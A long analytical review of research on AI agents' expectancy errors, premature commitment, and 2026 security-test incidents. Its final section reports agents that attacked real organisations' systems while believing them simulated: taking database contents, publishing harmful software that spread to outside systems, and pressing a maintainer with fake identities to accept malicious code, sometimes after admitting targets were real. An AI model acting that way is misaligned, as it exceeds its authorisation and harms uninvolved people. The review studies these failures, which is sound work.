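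One comparison seems to point the other way, but I would give it little weight beside the test with hidden names. On the full set of questions, agents followed reversed evidence in 62% of runs where they had answered correctly without data, and in 57% of the rest. If prior knowledge were the obstacle, the first figure should be lower. However, there were only three questions out of 18 that the agents rarely knew the answer to. They followed the reversal every time on two of these and never on the third, and the third also allows a second defensible analysis.

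Zhang and Li also used four invented problems in statistical genetics, so the agents had no published findings to remember. After a reversal, the Claude agents' answers changed correctly in 53% of cases. Two runs on identical data agreed in only 47% of cases, so the agents followed the evidence about as well as their consistency between runs allowed. Their accuracy was low. On the original data, Opus 5.5 passed 42% of the time and Haiku 4.5 never passed.

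### When distrusting the data is reasonable

A biologist who opened a file in which PAX7 marked endothelial cells would probably suspect a labelling error, and Bayes' rule can justify that suspicion. Suppose the biologist gives a probability of 0.999 that the marker is PECAM1 and 0.001 that it is PAX7, and thinks that one file in 1,000 has these labels swapped. After seeing the file, the biologist should lower the probability of PECAM1 to about one half. If swapped labels are more common, PECAM1 remains the better answer.

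The wording of the PECAM1 question strengthens the objection. The question is which gene the researchers used, and they did use PECAM1, so an agent that remembers this can answer correctly whatever the file contains. Hiding the names shows that prior knowledge kept agents from following the data, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a careful scientist who could no longer recognise anything odd in a file would also stop distrusting it.

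Zhang and Li offer two checks on whether agents kept the official answer because they justifiably distrusted the data. First, in most runs that kept the official answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict, though we would expect a scientist who suspected an error to report it. The agents did show some doubt, claiming full support from the data in only 13% of those runs. The second check uses reversals that look biologically ordinary, such as a change in which cell type is most common. The Claude agents followed these in 67% of runs and the other reversals in about 57%, by my calculation from the published figures. If justified distrust were the main reason for keeping the official answer, the gap should be much wider.

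In some runs, the agent explicitly said that it distrusted the data. Sonnet 5 received a file in which RHO, a gene normally active in the eye's rod cells, was active in cone cells instead. It decided that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and answered "rods", adding that it had relied on known biology. That judgment is defensible, but Zhang and Li object that the agents doubted evidence only when it contradicted the expected answer.

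### Pictures that contradict expectations

Zhang and Li tested no people, so we can't tell from their figures whether agents meet Arkin's standard of doing better than humans. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with pictures, given to both people and 16 models. Its 554 pairs each contain an ordinary picture and one in which something has an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. The task was to count the parts.

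| | Correct on ordinary pictures | Correct on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. Poor counting alone would have produced a wider spread of wrong numbers, so most of these look like expectancy errors. Distrusting the evidence is also less justified here, because the question was about the subject in the picture.

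The human figures overstate individual accuracy, though, because each is based on the majority vote of 25 people per picture, which hides individual mistakes. If each person were right 70% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. Even 70% would beat the models' average, and people saw each picture for only a few seconds. The models answered with reasoning switched off, but switching it on in four open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by an average of only 3.8 percentage points.

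Earlier models had this problem too. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found that five models were always right when asked whether an ordinary animal had its usual number of legs, but averaged 25% accuracy on altered pictures of familiar subjects. A closer look doesn't reliably help either. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models a cropped or enlarged view of the altered part. The better of the two views raised accuracy by 4.5 points for GPT-5 and 11.8 for Claude Sonnet 4, but it helped only one of the six open models, by half a point. The prompts in this study first drew attention to what the models would usually expect, which probably made the test harder.

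Models can describe evidence they never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about pictures without attaching any. On average, leading models confidently described details of the missing pictures more than 60% of the time. On six standard tests, four of these models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy without the pictures, so a high score on these tests is weak evidence that a model used the pictures.

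Evidence from medical questions is similar but less conclusive. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the pictures in 40 questions with ones that supported a different answer option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, but Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new pictures may also have been harder to interpret.

### When false evidence wins

Agents sometimes abandon correct prior knowledge when search results contradict it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) edited web search results to give a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. Agents running on 14 models adopted the false answer in 68.0% of cases. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they still adopted it in 56.4% of cases. On a smaller set of questions, four stronger models, including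 Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, gave up correct answers in 33–40% of cases.

These results are more compatible with Zhang and Li's than they seem. In both experiments, agents followed the supplied evidence over their prior knowledge more often than not, but Zhang and Li count this as success and Yang and colleagues count it as failure. An agent that always believed its tools would score perfectly on the reversed files and terribly on the false searches. To do well on both, an agent would have to judge how likely each source is to be wrong and tell the user about any conflict. Yang and colleagues found that agents rarely told the user, even when their reasoning had questioned the false result and included the right answer.

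Expectation still affected which false search results agents adopted. When the result was an unrelated value, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, adoption fell to 12.6%. The form of the evidence probably matters too. A search result contains an answer, much like the advice in earlier experiments, whereas Zhang and Li's agents had to infer one from measurements.

Some models trust their own reasoning over a tool's output, even when the tool returns a plain answer. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied small open models that solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. Among wrong answers where the model's reasoning conflicted with the code's output, the models followed their own reasoning more than half the time. In at least 15% of all wrong answers, the code had been right. Looking only at wrong answers makes this preference look worse than it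 is, because it leaves out cases where the model avoided a mistake by ignoring faulty code. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) also reports that models may favour either memory or the tool, depending on conditions.

An agent can also miss contrary evidence because it never looks for it. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested agents on recent deaths that the models could not have learned about in training. For example, it compared a direct question about whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare was alive, which a search would answer, with an indirect request to suggest veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword for a book. When the models were set to reason at length and used their own search tools, accuracy was typically 27.5 points lower on indirect requests than on direct questions. In most setups, more than three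 quarters of the failures happened because the agent never checked whether the person was still alive. *BlindToChange* included only requests for which the model had always named the dead person when it couldn't search, so failures would be less common in everyday use.

### Evidence that suggests an answer without settling it

The *Vincennes* crew also drew conclusions from signs that proved little, such as the airliner's silence on the radio. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested whether uninformative evidence makes models more likely to commit to an answer. It asked twelve models whether a share price would be higher ten trading days later, which is close to a coin flip. The models could give a probability, search the web, or decline on the grounds that nobody could know. They gave a probability in 6.5% of cases when they saw only the question, 14.8%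 when they also saw two past prices, and 54.0% when they saw a full panel of market indicators.

In a further experiment, Aggarwal replaced the figures on the panel with figures from another date. Models answered in 36.8% of cases with the false panel, 37.6% with the real one, and 24.5% when they saw only a few figures. They could not detect the substitution, so treating both panels alike was not in itself an error. But the similar response rates suggest that the panel's appearance mattered more than its contents.

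Aggarwal counted any probability as a "commitment", even 51%, so the word is a strong one for what was measured. With the full panel, the models' probabilities were on average only 7.7 points away from 50%, up from 4.7 with the bare question. Just 7.5% of responses were 15 or more points away. The panel mostly changed whether models gave a probability, rather than which probability they gave. An agent that trades shares on these forecasts could still lose money, and the forecasts were slightly worse than saying 50% every time.

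Three Claude models accounted for most of the difference between the short and full panels, with Sonnet 5 going from 4% to 63%. Four of the twelve models never gave a probability in that experiment, although one of them mostly produced unreadable output. Three others nearly always gave one, whichever panel they received.

True evidence can also mislead if a reader infers a connection that isn't there. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave models true fragments about news events that suggested a rumour but did not establish it. Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours in more than 65% of runs. In one case, a model saw reports of hostages in a Sydney café alongside a count of 13 people and concluded that there were 13 hostages. Hu and colleagues chose the fragments to mislead, so ordinary news would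 presumably cause fewer such errors.

The models in this experiment had no earlier belief in the story, which came from the fragments themselves. The *Vincennes* crew may have come to suspect an F-14 in a similar way, from true reports that did not establish that the aircraft was one.

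## Measurements of when a model settles on an answer

An agent in Zhang and Li's experiment answered PECAM1 although its data pointed to PAX7, and nobody could see when it had decided. It might have settled on PECAM1 before opening the file, or it might have read the file and then explained the result away. Other researchers have tried to measure when a model settles on an answer, either by interrupting its reasoning and forcing an answer or by comparing the network's internal states across repeated runs.

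### Interrupting the reasoning

An experimenter can stop a reasoning model partway through its written steps and force it to answer. For example, the experimenter might keep the first ten sentences of a 40-sentence trace, add the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, and record what the model writes next or the probability it gives to each option. After repeating this for every sentence, the experimenter counts the model as settled from the point where the forced answer stops changing for good.

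By this measure, models often settle early. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* that Qwen3-4B's forced answers changed in only 32% of queries, and almost never when the model had to choose a tool. Stopping the model once its answer had stabilised cut about 500 tokens per query but lowered accuracy by 2%, so the later reasoning sometimes corrected an answer.

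Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that models often go from doubt to near-certainty in a single sentence. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to mathematics problems, the largest one-sentence rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. When a model settled on an answer depended mainly on which model it was. Gemma 4 26B often settled after 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. These figures exclude questions that the models could answer correctly without reasoning, on which they would have settled even earlier.

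To test whether the text after that point matters, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the settling point, and in 95% when they altered 20% of those after it. Much of the later text was rechecking, which seems to have had little influence on the answer. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, though, because the model could still use its original working when only the later text was altered.

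A forced answer shows what a model would say if stopped, but the model may not have already decided on that answer. The settling point can also be identified only after the run ends, because until then the model could still change its answer.

### Beliefs and actions in a grid world

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) applied this method to an agent running on gpt-oss-20b. The agent had to cross a small grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Before each move it saw the whole map, reasoned, and chose left, right, up or down. The researchers interrupted 1,276 of these decisions at up to 80 points each.

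The average probability of the agent's eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. The chance of a change between one interruption and the next fell from 13.3% in the first tenth to 1.9% in the last tenth. The preference settled at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. The text clearly announced a choice in 753 decisions. In 99.87% of these, the preference had settled before the announcement, with a median lead of 523 tokens.

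That lead depends on a strict definition of an announcement. Okcu and colleagues counted a sentence as an announcement only if it was a conclusion that named the final move and no later sentence mentioned a different one. The agent typically first mentioned a candidate move 30% of the way through, and it settled before any such mention in only 37% of decisions. Someone reading along would therefore often have seen the agent weighing moves before it settled, but would have learned much later which move it had settled on.

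Okcu and colleagues describe the model as settling gradually, whereas Scalena and colleagues found a sharp transition in the same model. Averaging could explain part of the disagreement, because sharp transitions that happen at different times in different decisions produce a smooth average. But a single sharp transition can't account for six changes of preference. The model may change its preference more often in navigation than in mathematics because two moves can be equally good.

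The researchers also tested whether the agent's preferred move changed because it had corrected a belief. At many points in 46 decisions, they asked the model six questions about whether there was a wall in each direction, whether it held the key, and whether the door was open. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. The answers were 82.8% accurate before the model settled on a move and 83.0% accurate afterwards. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. In three other decisions, which the researchers picked out as failures, the agent walked into a wall that it correctly reported when asked.

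These failures differ from expectancy errors because the agent could describe the map correctly and still move badly. But the six questions covered only its immediate surroundings, so its answers would have been the same even if its estimate of the shortest route had changed.

Okcu and colleagues also directly estimated the gap between belief and action. They decoded the agent's belief about its situation from the network's internal states and inferred from its choices how much it valued each possible next position. The gap is how much less valuable the chosen move was than the best move, given that belief. It fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, so reasoning seems to have brought actions more closely into line with beliefs, even though the decoded beliefs became vaguer. The size of the gap is uncertain because the model of the agent's values predicted only 29% of new moves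 before reasoning and 45% afterwards, while random guessing among the four available moves would get 25%.

The main limitation for studying scenario fulfillment is that the map gave the agent all the information it needed from the start. No contrary evidence arrived during the reasoning, so an agent that settled on an answer halfway through was not ignoring any.

The researchers came closer to such a test when they added a sentence to the agent's reasoning saying that, on a second look at the grid, its second-choice move was correct. The agent's forced answer switched to that move in every case where the probability of its eventual move had been below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases. A settled preference was therefore easy to overturn, though the added sentence asserted a conclusion rather than presenting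 evidence. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) also suggests that an answer can form early and still be open to change. It reports that deleting the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, but that substituting incorrect reasoning changed answers more often.

### Comparing internal states across runs

Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier, to read an answer from a network's internal states, or activations. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could in some cases read a model's decision to call a tool before the model had written any reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026), by contrast, describes a model whose decision on whether to intervene was barely readable before reasoning and almost perfectly so afterwards.

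A successful probe may also detect something other than a decision, so its success alone doesn't establish that a model has settled on an answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained probes at the point just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate in a logic puzzle. The probes identified the candidate it was about to mention 97% of the time, but its final answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. With a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to decode than the next mention.

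Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, took a different approach that doesn't require reading an answer from the states. An agent running on Llama-3.1-70B answered 100 questions by searching for documents, with ten runs per question. At the fourth step of each run, the researchers recorded the internal state at the last word the model wrote. For each question they then calculated

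similarity = sum of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs / [n(n − 1)/2]

where hᵢ is the internal state in run i and n is the number of runs. The cosine is 1 if two states point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Ten runs make 45 pairs. With three runs whose cosines were 0.98, 0.94 and 0.90, the similarity would be 0.94.

They compared this with how much the runs varied in length (the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the mean). The correlation was −0.35, so questions with more similar internal states at step four tended to have runs of more consistent length. It accounts for about 12% of the variation between questions. Mehta and Datta found the correlation while searching 55 combinations of step and layer, but it remained significant after they corrected for the search.

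Two other models showed the same pattern, with correlations of −0.65 for Qwen-2.5-72B and −0.36 for Phi-3 at the fourth step. On a second set of questions, Llama's correlation reached −0.83 at the third step. These are the strongest values from several layers or steps, so they probably overstate the typical correlation, but the direction was consistent.

Similarities in the text that the agents retrieved explain much of the association. Ten agents that open the same database log will have similar internal states and probably take a similar number of steps, whether or not any of them has settled on an answer. In the experiment, the similarity of the retrieved text predicted the variation in length better than the internal states did, with a correlation of −0.63. When Mehta and Datta controlled for that text, the association with internal states disappeared. It was also absent on the hard questions,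 where the correlation was −0.02, but was −0.57 on the easy ones.

The agent's internal states were also about as similar across runs on the 21 questions it nearly always got wrong (0.93), where it usually repeated one answer, as on the 62 it usually got right (0.90). Mehta and Datta conclude that their measure detects stability but can't show whether a commitment was wrong or premature. Premature commitment requires an agent to reject evidence that would have changed its course, and they never observed this.

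### Premature confidence and flawed reasoning

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, use a looser definition that requires no contrary evidence. They cut each reasoning trace at eleven evenly spaced points, from 0% to 100%. At each point they forced several answers and measured confidence as the share that matched the model's final answer. They called confidence premature if its rank correlation with position in the trace was below 0.4, and progressive otherwise. A second model, o3-mini, then checked the reasoning for flaws such as contradictions and ignored evidence.

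| Questions | Flaws per trace, premature confidence | Flaws per trace, progressive confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Graduate-level science | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| Legal reasoning | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| Multi-step reasoning | 1.14 | 1.05 |

Premature confidence was associated with more flaws on all four sets of questions, but the difference was large only on the common-sense questions. There it held even among correct answers. With a slightly stricter threshold, 12.5% of the prematurely confident traces that reached a correct answer contained a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the others.

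The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning before it, as we would expect if the model settled on the answer first. But the published example of this flaw is unconvincing. The model was asked which idea a man called James might not like. It reasoned that James would probably favour one option and chose another, so its answer was consistent with its reasoning. The mistake seems to have been made by o3-mini, the checker, though using DeepSeek-R1 as the checker gave the same overall pattern.

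A rank correlation also ignores how high the confidence is. A model whose confidence climbs steadily from 96% to 100% scores a perfect 1 and counts as progressive, although it was nearly certain from the start. A model that stays at 30% until the last cut and then jumps to 100% scores only 0.5. Gai and colleagues tried thresholds up to 0.8, and this late decision would count as premature under the stricter ones.

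They report that premature confidence grows with model size. In Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the share of prematurely confident traces on chemistry questions rose with each increase in size, even among correct answers. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar trend in the DeepSeek-R1 family and suggest that larger models know more. If so, larger models often settle sooner because they have less to work out.

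The evidence that it also grows with difficulty is weaker. It comes from Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and uses another score:

score = 0.5c₀ + 0.3c₂₀ + 0.1c₄₀ − 0.1c₆₀ − 0.3c₈₀ − 0.5c₁₀₀

Here c₂₀, for example, is the confidence after 20% of the reasoning, and a higher score means more premature confidence. On this task, "confidence" meant how often the model gave the correct answer when interrupted. After ordinary training, a model averaged −0.276 on an easy version and −0.018 on a hard one. A model that never found the correct answer would score zero, which is higher than both averages, even if it had not settled on any answer early. The trained model solved 79% of the easy puzzles and 19% of the hard ones, so failure to solve the puzzles probably explains part of the difference in scores.

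Boppana and colleagues found the opposite effect of difficulty. On questions that mostly needed recall, probes and forced answers revealed DeepSeek-R1's final answer well before another model could identify it by reading the reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods became better at predicting the final answer together as the reasoning progressed. DeepSeek-R1 could make progress on those questions by reasoning, whereas the much smaller Countdown model mostly could not. Difficulty may therefore delay settling when reasoning helps the model.

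In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (September 2026) studied early commitment in cases where they knew the model's confidence was unjustified. In one test, they included a hint in the prompt that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain value. They classed an answer as a shortcut if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it. After each reasoning step, they measured how concentrated the model's probabilities were on a few possible answers.

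Shortcut answers tended to show high confidence earlier. Detection was measured as the chance that a random shortcut answer scores higher than a random honest one, so guessing would give 0.5. For Qwen2.5-3B with the professor's hint, the figure was 0.78 in mathematics and 0.64 in code. It reached 0.87 in mathematics after training on problems whose question numbers gave away the answers. Early confidence can therefore indicate that a model relied on an outside suggestion, but not reliably enough to judge a single answer. The hints in these tests were correct, so committing early led to right answers.

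### What stated confidence measures

Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model how sure it is, though simpler, is unreliable. When they asked Qwen2.5-3B whether its answer to a mathematics problem would pass a check, the detection score for the professor's hint was 0.28. The model usually rated its shortcut answers as less likely to pass than its honest ones. In the other two mathematics settings, its ratings were nearly useless for detecting shortcut answers.

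Kumaran tested more directly what stated confidence measures. A model answered a question and stated its confidence. It then saw its answer again and either committed to it, which would supposedly show it to a fictitious user, or replaced it with "I don't know". Nobody had told the model about this choice when it stated its confidence. Kumaran used the same 0-to-1 detection measure to compare how well stated confidence predicted the choice with how well it predicted whether the answer was right.

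Across eight models, stated confidence predicted commitment to an answer better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 on average. In reasoning models, this pattern appeared in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set. The probabilities that non-reasoning models gave to the answer options predicted commitment and correctness about equally well.

Such a gap could appear even if stated confidence were only the model's estimate of being right. If a model commits whenever that estimate passes some threshold, the estimate will predict commitment better than it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could explain. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted commitment (median 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). Inside Gemma 4 31B, a probe applied just after the answer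 predicted the later choice at 0.94 and correctness at only 0.66.

This makes self-reports a weaker warning of the error Arkin described. Suppose the web shop agent has wrongly settled on the database as the cause, and an engineer asks how sure it is. If the reply mostly reflects the agent's readiness to act on its diagnosis, the agent will sound most confident in the cases the engineer needs to catch. Stated confidence still has some value, because the models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones. But the models were answering quiz and exam questions, and Kumaran didn't test whether stated confidence falls when an agent meets evidence against its diagnosis.

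### When settling early does harm

Early settling often means that a question is easy. When Boppana and colleagues stopped models once a probe could predict the answer with high confidence, the models used up to 80% fewer tokens on the recall questions and 30% fewer on the graduate-level ones, with similar accuracy. *SanSi* (2026) describes a different kind of model, which processes a question in repeated loops. Answers that never changed after the first loop were right 82.2% of the time, and those that settled later were right less often.

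The rate of early settling among mistakes can be misleading on its own. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) reports that in 33.8% of a vision model's reasoning errors, the model already favored the wrong option by the midpoint and continued to favor it. Without the same figure for correct answers, we can't tell whether early settling made errors more likely. Even a higher rate among errors wouldn't prove that settling early caused them, since the model might have lacked the knowledge to do better however long it waited.

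To show that settling on an answer does harm, an experimenter would need to vary when contrary evidence arrives. The web shop agent could receive the log showing a normal load either just before or just after its diagnosis settles. The log is the same in both cases, so a careful agent should end up about equally sure that the database is at fault. If the agent drops a wrong diagnosis only when the log comes early, settling has kept it from correcting the mistake.

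The experimenter would also need cases where the diagnosis is right and the late evidence is false, to catch agents that change their diagnosis whenever evidence contradicts it. Another set of runs should deliver the log equally late to an agent that hasn't settled on a diagnosis, in case models use late evidence differently from early evidence. Mehta and Datta propose a related experiment in which every run receives the same retrieved documents while the reasoning varies. This would separate the effect of the shared evidence from the effect of the agent's own processing.

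*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) comes closest to testing for harm. Its experiments gave models earlier reasoning alongside documents and asked for an answer. For Qwen3-4B on one set of questions, removing the reasoning changed 44.8% of answers, while removing all the documents changed 24.0%. Evidence helped most when it came before the reasoning reached a conclusion, and a wrong conclusion already in the text often overrode the evidence. In some of these tests the researchers inserted the wrong conclusion, so it is unclear how often an agent's own conclusion would override evidence.

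## Incidents in which agents misjudged whether a situation was real

In most of the laboratory tests, the researchers supplied the wrong conclusion or ended the run after a few dozen steps. During security tests in 2026, several agents wrongly concluded on their own that the systems they were attacking were part of an exercise. The systems belonged to real organisations, and the agents kept working for hours as evidence against their conclusion accumulated.

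### Anthropic's report of July 2026

The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, a security company, built them for Anthropic, which develops Claude. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

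Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents, each affecting a different organisation, in six of those runs. The table also draws on the longer reassessment that Anthropic published on 9 September.

| Model | Signs that the systems were real | How the model interpreted them | What it did |
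|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A working website with real users' data | It recognised in all four runs that the site was real. In two, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. | It carried on and took data from the company's database. |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Genuine security certificates, the correct date, and outside computers that installed its software | It briefly considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated. It took the outside computers for scripted actors. | It published harmful software in a public registry. The software ran on 15 outside systems, and the model got into one security company's database. |
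| An unnamed research model (one run) | Genuine certificates and, later, a real company's name | It concluded that it was in a sealed copy of the whole internet, and much later recognised the company as real. | It broke into one company's application, then stopped. |

According to secondary accounts, one model convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, one continued after recognising that the systems were real, and one stopped. The July report supports all three statements, but each omits something important.

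Mythos 5 wrote that on the real internet its plan would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but by the next step it was again fairly confident that the internet was simulated. It never tested this systematically in a run of almost 1,900 steps. One of its reasons for believing the internet was simulated was that the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. It had presumably learned to expect an earlier year from its training data. If so, its prior knowledge led it to reject accurate data, as happened with the agents with the reversed gene files.

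Opus 4.7 continued an attack after recognising that the company was real, but it seems to have misjudged whether it had permission, rather than whether the company was real. When Anthropic later reran parts of one log and interrupted the model with questions, the model said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that it was authorised to access the system. The attack ended when the site stopped responding, not because the model chose to stop.

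The research model stopped on its own. In July, Anthropic noted that this model was the newest of the three and that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but cautioned against drawing conclusions from three incidents. The reassessment weakens that reading, because when Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions in about 43% of runs. The true figure could be much lower if runs that don't stop early are unlikely to stop later.

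The reassessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command to do so failed. It tried seven more times during the run, and in the meantime it broke into an outside organisation's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise. It never described its surroundings as simulated, and it raised the possibility that the machine was unrelated to the exercise in only 1% of its reasoning passages. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

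Anthropic also withdrew a central claim of the July report, that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic now thinks it relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs, and that Claude's reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated.

### A fictional company with a real name

According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers had invented a company name for the exercise in the Opus 4.7 incident without realising that it matched a real internet domain. The agent's instructions gave both the name and the internal addresses of the simulated company. In most runs the agent stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful it targeted the real domain.

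An OpenAI model made the same mistake as Claude. OpenAI (2026) describes a test by Irregular in which the model, also told that it had no internet access, broke into a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. Irregular says that its customers' later disclosures concern the same underlying problem, so OpenAI's account isn't evidence of a second, unrelated problem.

A matching name is good evidence that a site is the target if the agent has no other information, but here the agent also had addresses that pointed elsewhere. Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 steps failing to get the answer from the intended target before it found the real company, and Irregular says that such errors usually came hundreds of turns into a run. By then, an agent could reasonably suspect that it had been looking in the wrong place. But the same failures gave it a reason to accept any new target, so one can't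 tell from the timing whether it was reasoning well or badly.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

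iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Mythos 5 also mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in keywords and internet addresses. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that the model had first tried permitted methods and failed, and that it hadn't adequately checked whether the project was related to its target.

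AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so a false instruction about isolation can't explain this incident. According to OpenAI, the prompt also identified the networks that the agents could attack. In some runs, however, the prompt wrongly ruled out the intended solution, so the agent had reason to think it couldn't succeed within the rules. But AISI found that agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

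AISI says in its report that it can't be certain when agents understood they were acting in the real world, or to what extent they thought they were in a fictional test. It calls the evidence so far "a mixed picture".

AISI researchers later put models into simulated versions of the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos 5 often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent results in models from other developers.

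### Three explanations

The agents may have made an expectancy error, seeing a simulation because they expected one. They may have reasonably trusted a false instruction. Or they may have known, or at least suspected, that real people could suffer and carried on anyway. The logs should look different in each case:

| Explanation | What the logs should show |
|---|---|
| Expectancy error | The agent calls an output simulated, although a copy with the same instructions but without its history calls it real. Once it recognises a real target, it stops. |
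| Reasonable trust | The agent checks the instruction when it meets contrary signs and becomes less sure as they accumulate. |
| Knowing disregard | The agent acknowledges that real people may be harmed and carries on. Stronger signs of reality change what it writes but not what it does. |

An agent's trust in a prompt that says it is in a simulation may be more reasonable than it appears. Security exercises often contain realistic details, as Anthropic points out, so a convincing website is weak evidence against a simulation. Suppose the prompt leads an agent to start with odds of 999 to 1 that it is in a simulation. Ten independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, would only bring the odds to about even. The signs also aren't independent, because a good enough copy of the internet would produce all of them, so together they would shift the odds less.

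This reasoning can go wrong because an agent that accepts the idea of a perfect copy can explain away almost anything it sees, and it may fail to account for how unlikely such a copy was to begin with. Few test designers would build working payment services and thousands of unrelated companies for a single exercise.

Training may have strengthened the expectation that a situation is simulated. Anthropic says that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may lean towards that conclusion whenever they are uncertain. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. It was right about the surroundings in those cases, and its experience in training had rarely contradicted the expectation.

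Expectancy errors can occur in short tasks and without a false instruction. In an everyday demonstration, chatbots reported seeing a pen fall when it had not. They may have reported what they expected, but they could also have been agreeing with the user or describing the scene carelessly. This anecdote doesn't establish which of these happened or how often chatbots make such mistakes.

### What happened when Anthropic edited the logs

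Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from its run, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly said this about roughly 1% of them, had described 72% as part of the simulation, and had not addressed the question for the rest. The gap was narrower in the period when the research model was testing whether the internet was real. Fresh copies judged 66% of the outputs from that period to be real, compared with 31% in the run.

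The comparison changed several things at once, so it is weaker evidence of expectancy error than it appears. The copies answered a direct question, while the original model was working on its task. They also lacked the earlier context, including the false instruction and the model's own reasoning. A fairer test would give the copies the instruction along with each output. If they still judged most outputs to be real, trust in the instruction couldn't explain the gap.

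The change in Mythos 5's answers over time is harder to explain as reasonable trust. Anthropic paused copies of the run at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers shortly after it decided to publish the software, about 15% by step 250, and near zero when it published. The evidence that the internet was real had grown in the meantime, so a careful agent should have become more worried. Acknowledgements rose to about 40% after the scaffold replaced the long context with a summary for the second time, which suggests that the accumulated text had helped to sustain the denial.

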